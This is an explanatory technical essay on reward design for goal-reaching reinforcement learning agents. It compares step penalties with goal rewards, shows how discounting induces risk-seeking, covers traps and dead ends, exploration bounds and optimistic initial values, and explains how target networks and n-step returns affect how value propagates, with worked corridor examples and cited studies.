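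*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents without such a correction. Those whose learned rewards were always positive ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In environments with several possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate, because agents ended episodes without completing the task. Agents trained with rewards designed to avoid both biases took slightly longer per episode but completed the task. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows the same dependence on sign in theory. It models death as a state with zero reward forever after, and finds that idealised agents avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative.

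A step limit can also end an episode. Suppose the agent presses left in cell 0 until it reaches the limit. If the learning algorithm treats this as a real ending, it uses a value of 0 for the next state, and the target for the final step is −1. That is the correct value for cell 8, so cell 0 is treated as if it were next to the goal. To avoid this, the algorithm has to bootstrap from its value estimate for the state where the run stopped.

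### The last step, and goals the agent cannot hold

The agent loses a point for the step into the goal in the corridor, but not in the robot tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues. They also have a toy task in which the agent changes one bit of a string at a time until the string matches a target. In that task, the agent loses a point for the final step, as in the corridor.

Whether the last step is penalized makes no difference to which policy is best from a state outside the goal, provided the episode ends on arrival. If the last step is free, a path of d steps has d − 1 penalties instead of d. The value with every step penalized is −1 plus γ times the value with the last step free. The choice does affect the distances read off the values. With the last step free, cells 8 and 9 both have a value of 0 for a goal at cell 9, although cell 8 is one step away. The triangle inequality also fails.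 Without discounting, the legs from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 9 appear to take 3 and 4 steps, for a total of 7, while the direct trip appears to take 8. Adding the missing step back to each distance fixes both problems.

A larger difference arises if the episode continues after the agent arrives. The bit-flipping task has no "do nothing" action, so an agent that reaches the target string must spoil it on the next step. The corridor has the same property for most goals. The agent can stand still at cell 0 or cell 9, by walking into the wall, but with the goal at cell 4 it has to step off and come back. Its rewards then alternate between 0 and −1, and the value of the goal itself is −γ/(1 − γ²), or about −49.7 at γ = 0.99. For a start d steps away the value is

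V*(s, g) = −1/(1 − γ) + γ^d/(1 − γ²)

This value still falls with distance, so the agent takes the shortest route to cell 4. But values are no longer comparable between goals. If the goal is cell 4, a value of about −50 means that the agent is practically there, but in a longer corridor where the agent can stay at the goal, the same value means that the goal is 69 steps away.

It can also change the best policy when several states count as success. Suppose cells 4 and 9 both count and the agent is in cell 6. If the episode ends on arrival, the agent should go to cell 4, which is two steps away. If the episode continues, it should take the three steps to cell 9 and stay there, for a return of −2.97, because going to cell 4 and repeatedly stepping off and back on returns −50.7. Continuing the episode changes the task from reaching a goal to reaching one and staying there. In the sliding task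 of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the robot has to hit a puck so that it comes to rest at the target. Ending the episode as soon as the puck touched the target would also reward a shot that slid past it.

### A sure route and a gamble

Discounting can change the best policy when moves are random, whereas with fixed moves it changed only the values. Suppose one route to the goal always takes 10 steps, and another takes either 2 or 20, with equal probability. The second route takes 11 steps on average, so without discounting, an agent with a step penalty takes the first.

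With discounting, both kinds of reward rank policies by the average of γ^T, where T is the arrival time. At γ = 0.9, this average is 0.349 for the sure route and (0.810 + 0.122)/2 = 0.466 for the gamble, so the agent gambles even though it arrives later on average. The gamble has the same value as a certain trip of 7.25 steps. The preference reverses at a γ of about 0.975. At γ = 0.99, the sure route is slightly better, with 0.904 against 0.899.

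The reason is the shape of γ^T, which drops steeply at first and then levels off. Arriving after 2 steps instead of 10 gains 0.461, while arriving after 20 instead of 10 loses only 0.227. Economists study this effect in time lotteries, where the prize is fixed and the delivery date is random. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) gives the example of a passenger who knows the taxi fare but not when the taxi will come. A person who discounts by a convex function, such as γ^T, prefers a random date to a fixed date equal to its average.

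People's choices don't follow discounting very closely. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) cites an experiment with five choices between time lotteries, in which 2.9 per cent of subjects always took the riskier option, 12.4 per cent never did, and the other 84.7 per cent took it in some choices but not others. Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, find that a model of people who maximise the long-term growth rate of their wealth fits such experiments better than discounting does. So a discounted reward may not express what the person who ordered the robot would choose.

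Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, shows an exact connection between discounting and risk-seeking for goal-reaching agents. Economists model a preference for risk with a convex utility function, which rises more and more steeply as the total reward grows. Applying the utility function u(x) = (1/γ)^x to the undiscounted step-penalty return, −T, gives γ^T, which is γ times the discounted goal reward, γ^(T−1). Maximising the average discounted goal reward is therefore the same as maximising the average of a risk-seeking utility of travel time. Koenig notes that many researchers had already been maximising this kind of utility without knowing it.

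Koenig also reviews an older interpretation, in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying after every action, so it survives T steps with probability γ^T. At γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the sure 10-step route has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving to reach the goal, so it makes sense to take a chance on the 2-step trip. Planning this way makes little sense for a robot that doesn't have a one in ten chance of breaking down at every step.

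The distortion can be small. In one of Koenig's examples, a gripper has to stack three blocks in the order black, white, black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving one onto another takes one minute but fails nine times out of ten. The safest plan takes exactly six minutes. Another takes 21 minutes on average but could, with luck, take only three. If we express Koenig's results as a discount factor per minute, the six-minute plan is best for every factor above about 0.39, and the 21-minute plan becomes best only below about 0.01, which is lower than anyone would normally choose.

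Randomness also makes distances harder to read from values. On the slippery floor of the previous section, the trip from cell 0 to cell 9 takes 11.25 steps on average. At γ = 0.9, the average of γ^T is 0.310. Setting this average equal to γ^d, as if nothing were random, and solving for d gives 11.11 steps. The gap is small because the arrival time varies little. For the 2-or-20 gamble, the same calculation gives 7.25 steps, while the actual average is 11.

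### Traps

Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that can get stuck permanently, on steep slopes outdoors or staircases indoors, in tasks where reaching the goal matters more than travel time. They prove that with a step penalty and no discounting, the optimal plan "achieves the goal for sure (if this is possible)". Neither a discounted step penalty nor a discounted goal reward guarantees this. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The interaction of representations and planning objectives for decision-theoretic planning tasks*, state the result for reaching the goal from a given start, again provided that some plan can do so with certainty.

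A pair of plans from Koenig's thesis shows why. The risky plan reaches the goal in one step with probability one half and otherwise leaves the agent trapped forever. The safe plan always takes three steps. With γ = 0.5 in the discounted cases, the average returns are:

| Reward | Risky plan | Safe plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty, no discounting | −∞ | −3 | safe |
| Step penalty, discounted | −1.5 | −1.75 | risky |
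| Goal reward, no discounting | 0.5 | 1 | safe |
| Goal reward, discounted | 0.5 | 0.25 | risky |

The undiscounted step penalty rules out the risky plan for the same reason that it made a safe route better than the ledge in the previous section. The undiscounted goal reward also rules it out, because maximising that reward means maximising the probability of success, but it gives a safe plan of 3,000 steps the same value as a safe plan of three. With discounting, the total penalty for being stuck forever is only 1/(1 − γ), so the agent may accept some risk of getting stuck in order to reach the goal sooner.

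In this example the safe plan wins again once γ exceeds about 0.71, but even the usual factors near 1 can favour a risky plan if the safe route is long enough. An agent with discount factor γ will accept any probability of permanent failure below 1 − γ^k to save k steps. At γ = 0.99, it will accept a risk of just under 1 per cent to save a single step, and up to 63 per cent to save 100 steps.

The guarantee for the undiscounted step penalty holds only if the penalties continue in the trap. If the robot's fall down the stairs ends the episode without further penalties, the risky plan's return of −1 is higher than the safe plan's −3, for the same reason that the agent near the hatch did better by falling.

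Planners who want to keep discounting can remove the traps beforehand. Koenig proves that if the goal is achievable with certainty from every state, a plan that is optimal under the risk-seeking utility function always achieves it. If such a plan could leave the agent in a state from which it never reaches the goal, its utility from there would be zero. Changing an action to give the agent some chance of reaching the goal would make that utility positive, so the plan could not have been optimal. Planners therefore only need to delete every state from which no plan is certain to succeed, along with every action that might lead to one. Koenig and Liu use a technique of this kind, which they call selective state deletion. An agent that learns by trial and error cannot do this at the start because it does not know where the traps are.

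### When no plan is certain to succeed

Deleting the risky states does not help if every route has some risk, as when all routes cross the ledge. That would delete the start too, and the undiscounted step penalty gives all the policies the same value.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, considers a finite penalty D for entering a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. In the obvious version, a state can be worse than a dead end even though the agent might still reach the goal from it. Suppose D is 100, and a state has only one action, which has a penalty of 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected total penalty from this state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which is more than the 100 for a dead end. Increasing D doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any D, some action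 penalty produces the same result.

Their remedy is to let the agent give up in any state and take a penalty of D, so that no state has an expected total penalty above D. D is then the longest expected trip that the goal is worth. With D = 25, an agent 30 steps from the goal should give up at once. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers only on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. A business jet would almost guarantee arriving on time, but missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection is the better choice.

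For other tasks, such as the paper's example of a group climbing Everest, no finite penalty for failure seems right. The paper instead ranks plans by their probability of reaching the goal. If plans have equal probabilities, it compares their total step penalties, counting only the runs that succeed.

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object that under this strict order a tiny gain in the probability of success justifies any increase in penalty. The order ranks a 90 per cent chance of success with a total penalty of 1,000 above an 89 per cent chance with a total penalty of 1. They also prove that a charge D or a discount factor γ can reproduce this order only in part. For any two policies with different probabilities of success, a large enough D, or a γ close enough to 1, ranks the more reliable one higher. But for any fixed D or γ, there is some task in which the less reliable policy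 ranks higher. A value that favours the more reliable policy in one building may therefore fail to do so in a larger one.

Their alternative scores each run by adding a bounded utility for its cost to a constant bonus for reaching the goal. If the bonus exceeds the range of the cost utility, any run that succeeds scores higher than any run that fails, in every task. The agent can still accept some risk of failure to save time. For example, when the bonus equals the range, only a policy that succeeds at least half the time can outscore one that is certain to succeed.

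The drawback is that the best action now depends on the penalty the agent has already accumulated, as well as on where it is. Koenig, Muise and Sanner explain in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that exponential functions are the only non-linear utilities for which the current state is enough to choose the best action. That makes discounting easy to compute with, and they note that planners often use it purely for mathematical convenience.

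## Reaching the goal for the first time

With discounting, the step penalty and the goal reward rank all policies identically, but an agent that has never reached the goal can behave very differently under the two. Suppose the agent starts in cell 0 of the corridor with every Q-value at 0, and the goal is cell 9. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value and, to make the task harder, breaks ties in favour of left, then the drop, then right. Since moves have fixed results, it can use a learning rate of 1, so every update replaces the old Q-value with the target.

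With the goal reward, pressing left in cell 0 yields a reward of 0, and the best estimate for the next state is also 0, so the estimate stays 0. The same is true of every step until the agent enters cell 9. Nothing in the table changes, so this agent presses left forever. If it breaks ties at random instead, it wanders at random.

With the step penalty and no discounting, the estimates change at once:

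| Step | Cell | Action | New estimate for that action | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | left | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | left | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 | 2 |

After step 1, left has a lower value than right in cell 0, so the agent moves right. On step 6, in cell 1, it chooses right, which it has not tried, over left, whose value is now −2. From then on it needs three steps for each new cell, because it tries left, comes back and then goes right. In cell 6 it also tries the drop, lands in cell 2 and walks straight back. It reaches cell 9 on step 32. An agent that moves at random needs 201 steps on average. The drop more than doubles that average, which would be 90 without it.

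### From exponential to polynomial

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many steps such an agent can need to reach the goal for the first time. Their agent is greedy, uses only the estimates for its current state, and starts with the same estimate for every action outside the goal. The environment has finitely many states, each action always has the same result in a given state, and the agent can reach the goal from every state.

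Q-learning with the goal reward and initial values of zero is a random walk until it first reaches the goal, and the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Koenig gives the example of a chain of n states in which every state between the start and the goal has one action that leads a step forward and one that leads back to the start. A random walk there needs 3 · 2^(n−2) − 2 steps on average, or about 844 trillion for 50 states.

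With the step penalty and zero starts, the number of steps is at most proportional to eD, where e is the number of actions summed over all states and D is the largest distance from any state to the goal. The corridor run suggests a short argument for this. When the agent arrives on step 32, its estimates add up to exactly −32. Suppose the best estimate is U in the current state and U′ in the next one. The greedy action had the estimate U and now has −1 + U′, so it has fallen by 1 + U − U′. If every action changes the state, then summing over the whole run cancels all the U terms except those for the start and the goal, which are both 0. The total fall therefore equals the number of steps. No estimate ever falls below its true value, because it starts above that value and each update uses another estimate that is not too low. True values are never below −(D + 1), so the agent arrives within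 e(D + 1) steps. On the 50-state chain, that is 4,850. (Actions that leave the agent where it is, like pressing left in cell 0, can raise the bound, but only by a constant factor.)

When no two actions in a state lead to the same state, e is at most n² and D is at most n − 1, so the bound grows as n³. Koenig shows that discounting the step penalty does not change the agent's choices.

Reaching the goal quickly takes more than making tried actions look worse than untried ones. Koenig also analyses a rule that always picks the action the agent has used least often in its current state. Claude Shannon built this rule into an electronic maze-searching mouse in the late 1940s. On the chain, it can take as many steps as the random walk takes on average. The rule's count records only how often the agent has gone back to the start, whereas the Q-value of that action also includes the start's own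 falling estimate through bootstrapping.

In the worst case, any method that starts without knowledge of the graph needs on the order of n³ steps or more to reach the goal, where n is the number of states. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe a graph in which every state has actions leading back to all earlier states. Such a method may have to try all of those actions, which takes at least n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 165 for ten states. Remembering the graph can still help on other graphs. On one of theirs with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version that plans with a map of what it has seen needs at most 3,974.

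The reward convention matters much less when the agent can undo every move. On such graphs, the average number of steps a random walk needs is also at most proportional to eD. Grid worlds and sliding-tile puzzles belong to this class, and Koenig warns that they are therefore poor tests of exploration methods. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) makes a related point about measuring difficulty by the share of moves that earn a reward. It starts from a map with 101 moves, three of which lead to the goal. Removing up to four unrewarded moves raised the share of rewarded ones, but a random explorer then reached the exit less often.

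### Optimistic starting values

The goal reward works just as well with suitable starting values. The previous section's formula, V₋ = −(1 − γV₊)/(1 − γ), maps a step-penalty estimate of 0 to a goal-reward estimate of 1/γ, which is slightly more than any action can return. So if the goal-reward agent starts with estimates of 1/γ everywhere outside the goal, it takes the same 32 steps through the corridor. Koenig proves that starting with estimates of 1, which does not depend on γ, gives the same bound.

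A step-penalty agent with γ = 0.99 and all estimates starting at −100 learns nothing before it first reaches the goal, because each update gives −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. Starting below the value of never reaching the goal is worse, because the agent then favors actions it has already tried. With a goal reward, that value is 0. If the estimates start at −1 instead, pressing left in cell 0 raises the estimate for that action to −0.99, which is now the highest in the cell, so the agent keeps pressing left.

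Starting values that are too high can also slow learning. *ReversedQ* (2026) modifies a tabular algorithm whose starting values were twice the largest reward still obtainable. Halving those values kept them optimistic and had "a big impact" on learning speed.

When moves have random outcomes, an unlucky run can push an estimate below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never try that action again. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, also analyse a variant of Q-learning that avoids this problem by assuming the worst outcome of every move. For ordinary Q-learning, Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with optimistic starting values and a small enough constant learning rate, an update is unlikely to leave any estimate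 far below its true value. They tested this on a task with an easy exit worth 1 and a hard exit worth 10. Agents with low starting values settled on the easy exit and took longer to find the best policy than an agent that acted purely at random. With optimistic starting values, learning time grew exponentially more slowly as the task got larger.

### When there are too many states

A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is little help when that number grows exponentially with the size of the task. In the bit-flipping task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a string of n bits has 2^n states with n actions in each, so e is n · 2^n. The bound comes to n(n + 1) · 2^n steps, even though this is an easy kind of graph, where the goal is never more than n flips away and every flip can be undone.

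Even an explorer that never visited a state twice would go through about half of all the states on average before reaching the goal. For 40 bits, that is 550 billion states, which would take 17 years at a thousand steps per second. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that exploration bonuses cannot solve the task, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to explore. In their experiment, a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. With relabelling, it solved the task up to 50 bits.

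Policy-gradient methods do no better. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly, according to the returns that followed, without estimating values. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) allowed 17 steps per episode for strings of 16 bits, so an episode could reach at most 17 of the other 65,535 strings. Ordinary policy gradients did not perform above chance.

The size argument assumes that the agent learns nothing about a state until it gets there. Real tasks often have more structure, which a network can use to learn about states it hasn't reached. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) trained simulated robots without any reward, always giving them the same difficult goal. They learned simple skills before complex ones, and succeeded much more often than robots that practised on a range of goals chosen by people.

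### Neural networks

A neural network starts with small random outputs, some of them too low. Its outputs also depend on shared parameters, so training on one action can change the estimates for untried actions, which a table would leave at their starting values. In the extreme case, where a network gives one number for all states and actions, pressing left in cell 0 would lower the estimate for right by the same amount, and the agent would have no reason to switch. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) points out that a designer can easily make a network's first outputs high, but the outputs for untried actions may not stay high after a little training. The bound of Koenig and Simmons therefore does not apply to neural networks.

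A penalty per step often still helps an agent explore. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that subtracting a constant from every reward makes deep value-based agents explore more, and explains this as a change of starting values. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) offers a more direct comparison in MountainCar, a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In an enlarged valley with a goal reward, returning the car to its start at random times helped it learn. With the step penalty, exploration no longer limited learning, and the highest reset rates slightly hurt it.

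But the penalty has to apply to every step. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested a task in which agents must find a hidden path, with a small penalty only for steps off it. Success fell to zero for every network design. The agents stayed on known safe squares until the 128-step limit, because waiting there incurred no penalty. A penalty on every step would have applied equally to waiting and exploring.

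Other work tries to restore the optimism that networks lose. A common remedy is to add a reward bonus for unfamiliar states, but Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent receives this bonus only after visiting a state, so it does not encourage the first visit. Their method creates several fixed random networks f and trains a second network to match each one by bootstrapping, with f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′) as the reward. The intermediate terms cancel along a run, so the second network's correct value is f(s, a). The gap between the two networks is likely to be large for actions unlike any in the training data, and it can shrink to zero with experience. The agent adds the largest gap to the Q-value when it chooses an action. On several classic exploration tasks, this worked better than two kinds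 of reward bonus and an earlier ensemble method. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) builds optimism into a network's initial assumptions. The designer only has to know the largest possible reward, and the method solved exploration tasks up to 50 steps deep.

A step penalty doesn't help methods that only compare the returns of whole runs reach the goal for the first time, because failed runs of equal length have equal returns. Generative models trained with a success reward face the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model to repair software. In nearly every group of attempts, all the scores were zero, which gave no direction for improvement. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 0/1 reward was enough for mazes, which the starting model already solved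 fairly often, but gave little useful signal on two puzzles that the model almost never solved.

How often an untrained policy reaches the goal by chance is a useful early measurement. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found it a robust predictor of whether learning with a reward of −1 per step would succeed. They trained policies from camera images on four kinds of real robot within two to three hours.

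An agent that reaches the goal once may still not learn to reach it again. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested several deep agents on DeepSea, where an agent has to choose correctly between two actions at every step, so acting at random succeeds with probability 2^−N at depth N. At depth 12, the policy-gradient method A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and ended with a success rate of 89 per cent. At depth 14, it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs but ended with a success rate of zero.

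## Why a long delay before the goal slows learning

An agent's first arrival at the goal changes almost none of its estimates. Suppose the corridor agent learns from a goal reward, with a learning rate of 1 and all Q-values starting at 0. Its first arrival at cell 9 changes only the Q-value for going right in cell 8. In the second run, the step from cell 7 to cell 8 changes the Q-value for going right in cell 7, and so on. If every later run goes straight to the goal, the Q-values in cell 0 stay at 0 until the ninth run. With a learning rate of 0.1, each of the nine updates passes on only a tenth of the value, so the first non-zero estimate in cell 0 is a billionth of the correct one.

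### One step per sweep

The same delay occurs even if the agent knows the result of every move in advance and can update all states at once. This procedure is value iteration, and each round of updates is a sweep. With an undiscounted step penalty and initial values of 0, the values after k sweeps are

V_k(s) = −min(k, d(s))

The formula holds for k = 0. If it holds after k sweeps, the next sweep gives each state outside the goal −1 plus the highest value one step away. The best next state has distance d(s) − 1, so the new value is −1 − min(k, d(s) − 1), which equals −min(k + 1, d(s)). For a goal at cell 9, this gives:

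| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 sweep | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| After 3 sweeps | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| After 6 sweeps | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| After 9 sweeps | −9 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

After three sweeps, the values are correct from cell 6 onwards. In cell 6, going right already looks better than going left or taking the drop. In cell 3, left and right look equally good because both lead to a value of −3. At this point, a value of −3 only means that the goal is at least three steps away, and a cell from which the agent could never reach the goal would have the same value.

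A single sweep would be enough if the agent updated the cells in order from 8 down to 0, using each new value immediately. But that requires sorting the states by their distance to the goal, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Replaying the steps of a successful run backwards roughly follows this order and carries value along that run in one pass. Neural networks usually train on steps drawn at random from many runs, so they do not get this benefit.

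### Target networks

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually keep two copies of the network that estimates values. Training adjusts one copy, while the other, the target network, supplies the estimates for later states. The target network changes only occasionally, or moves slowly towards the trained copy. This keeps training stable, because otherwise every adjustment would also shift the targets of the next one. But if the target network has correct values only up to k steps from the goal, the trained copy can learn correct values up to k + 1 steps, and further training against the same targets will not reliably extend them. Each replacement of the target network therefore reliably extends the correct values by only one step, as one sweep does.

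In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) saw this effect in simulated robot arms and hands. They used hindsight relabelling with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor commands. Early in training, learning speed was often proportional to how frequently they updated the target network. But updating it too often or by too much made training unstable and the final policy worse.

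In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) move the target network 0.5 per cent of the way towards the trained copy at each gradient step (one update to the trained copy's parameters). A change therefore takes about 200 gradient steps to pass into the target network. Information about a goal 500 environment steps away needs roughly 100,000 gradient steps to travel back, even if the trained copy always fits its targets immediately.

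The number of steps also depends on how often the agent acts. In Plappert and colleagues' experiments, the arm chooses an action 25 times a second and holds it for 20 steps of the physics simulator, so a two-second episode has 50 actions. If the arm chose a new action at every simulator step, the episode would have 1,000 actions, and value would have to propagate back through 20 times as many steps. Plappert and colleagues note that performance falls to zero as the action rate grows without limit, partly for this reason and partly because exploration becomes inconsistent.

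### Bootstrapping or full returns

An agent can avoid the delay by waiting until a run ends and using the actual return from each state as the target. In the 14-step trip from cell 0 that includes the drop, the return is −8 from the drop and −3 from the later move right out of cell 6. Both are the correct Q-values, and the agent has them after a single run.

The return from cell 0 is −14, and further training on this run will never turn it into −9. Bootstrapping can reach −9 from the same data because the run contains every move of the shortest path. If the learner considers only recorded actions, its estimate for cell 6 converges to the value of the better of the two actions recorded there, and the estimates for cells 5 down to 0 build on that one. Full returns measure how well the data-collecting policy did. When that policy is random, they are noisy because the runs vary widely in length,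 so a reliable average requires many runs. *Transitive RL* notes that training a network directly on recorded trip lengths is biased when the policy or the environment is random, but is simple and stable and often works surprisingly well.

Bootstrapping accumulates errors because each estimate inherits the errors of the one it builds on. If every update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the undiscounted value of a state 500 steps from the goal is off by 5. Errors are often in the same direction, because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

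A compromise is the n-step return, which adds up n recorded rewards before bootstrapping:

target = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n max over a of Q(s_n, a)

Setting n to 1 gives ordinary bootstrapping, and setting it to the length of the run gives the full return. Value moves n steps per sweep, so a path of length d requires about d/n updates that build on one another. With n = 3 and recorded moves that follow the shortest path, the corridor takes three sweeps instead of nine.

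Multi-step targets can be wrong when the recorded moves are poor. Suppose the data contain an agent that goes right from cell 5, takes the drop and then goes right to cell 3. Even with a correct value of −6 for cell 3, the three-step target for going right in cell 5 is −3 − 6 = −9. The true value is −4, which a one-step target would give. The three-step target is too low because it includes the effect of the drop, which came after a good move. Hindsight relabelling makes this worse, because the agent chose the recorded actions to reach a different goal. Plappert and colleagues conclude that multi-step returns would need a correction in that setting, even though slow transfer of value often limited their training.

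Park and colleagues compared DQNs trained with one-step and 64-step updates on simulated combination locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Each lock arranges its states in a fixed, randomly chosen order. In each state, one action moves the agent forward one state and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is an undiscounted step penalty. As the lock got longer, the success rate of the one-step version fell faster. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step Q-values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

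Accumulated error is a more likely cause of this result than slow propagation alone. In the first state of the longest lock, the correct action is only one step better than the wrong one, while both values are around −4,000. Slow propagation alone probably doesn't explain the result because, by the estimate above, value needs about 800,000 gradient steps to cross that lock, and training lasted five million. The comparison does favour long updates in one respect, because half of the recorded sequences for the 64-step version consisted of 64 correct moves in a row, which real data rarely provide.

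### How much a wrong move costs

An error in the values only affects behaviour if it changes which action looks best. In a long corridor, an agent at distance d can move to distance d − 1 or to distance d + 1. Without discounting, the Q-values are −d and −(d + 2), so the gap is always 2. With discounting, it is

(γ^d − γ^(d+2))/(1 − γ) = γ^d (1 + γ)

This shrinks exponentially with distance:

| Distance d | Gap at γ = 1 | Gap at γ = 0.999 | Gap at γ = 0.99 |
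|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.21 | 0.013 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.00009 |

At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 500, the network has to distinguish two values near −99 that differ by 0.013. Changing to a goal reward doesn't help, because it divides the gap and the range of values by the same factor.

Raising γ widens the gap but also lets more error accumulate. If every update adds an error ε in the same direction, the total can reach 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the total has no upper limit.

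### Values in the wrong order

In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated how small errors affect values in a task where a four-legged robot crosses a giant maze. They took five expert routes of different lengths and calculated the value of each state backwards from the goal, with γ = 0.99. At each step back, they multiplied the next state's value by a random factor near 1. Values should rise at every step towards the goal, but when the random factor had a standard deviation of only 0.0005, the values far from the goal were already visibly out of order. The share of steps where the value fell increased with the noise and with the length of the route.

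With the step penalty, a little noise is enough to put states in the wrong order because the difference in value between neighbouring states shrinks with distance from the goal. The true difference between a state at distance d and the next one on the route is γ^(d−1). Far from the goal, values are close to −100, so the noise is about 0.05 per step. At 100 steps, the difference is 0.37 and the noise is slightly smaller than 0.05, so it almost never reverses the order. At 300 steps, the difference is also about 0.05, and about one pair in seven is in the wrong order. At 500 steps, the difference is 0.007, and about 45 per cent of pairs are in the wrong order, which is close to chance.

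This sensitivity depends on the noise being proportional to the value. Under a goal reward, neighbouring values differ by 1 per cent at every distance, so the same proportional noise would almost never change their order. The simulation also includes no training, so it does not measure how large a real network's errors are.

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks trained offline, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. They started with HIQL, a method in which a high-level policy chooses a subgoal some steps ahead and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. HIQL succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on many of eight difficult maze tasks. When they replaced the high-level policy with an oracle that always named the next maze cell on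 the shortest path, success rose to about 90 per cent. The low-level policy could therefore already reach nearby subgoals, and most of the failures came from the high-level policy choosing the wrong ones.

Both policies learn from the same value function. Ahn and colleagues compared it with the correct values along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. The two matched well close to the goal, but beyond a certain distance the learned values often rose and fell in the wrong places. A subgoal nearer to the goal could then have a lower value than the robot's current position, so the high-level policy learned to avoid it.

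### Shortening the horizon

To address this, Ahn and colleagues train the high-level value function on jumps of n recorded steps. Each jump has a penalty of 1 and one factor of γ, however many steps it contains, so a goal d steps away is only about d/n updates away. Suppose the goal is 2,000 steps away and a candidate subgoal is 100 steps closer to it. At γ = 0.99, the correct value rises by 0.0000003 from the current state to the subgoal with one-step updates, and by 1.9 with 20-step jumps.

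This changes two things at once, the number of updates and the strength of discounting. To separate them, Ahn and colleagues also trained the original method with γ raised to the power 1/n, which discounts distant goals just as mildly but still updates one step at a time. They used n = 15 for the four-legged robot, the ant, and n = 20 for the humanoid. The table gives success rates, followed by the share of state pairs on near-optimal routes whose values were in the right order:

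| Task | Original | Higher γ | n-step jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 4% (0.75) | 3% (0.76) | 75% (0.97) |
| Ant, giant maze | 2% (0.91) | 0% (0.79) | 37% (0.94) |
| Humanoid, large maze | 12% (0.76) | 22% (0.75) | 57% (0.89) |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 28% (0.71) | 2% (0.72) | 79% (0.94) |

Raising γ helped on only one task, so the number of updates seems to matter more than the discounting. Removing the discount altogether was not enough either. On another humanoid dataset for the giant maze, subgoals chosen with the undiscounted distances of Wang and colleagues led to a success rate of 12 per cent, against 92 per cent for the jumps. But the order of the values does not account for everything. For the ant in the giant maze, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose only from 0.91 to 0.94, while success rose from 2 to 37 per cent. (They measured the order on just five routes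 per dataset.)

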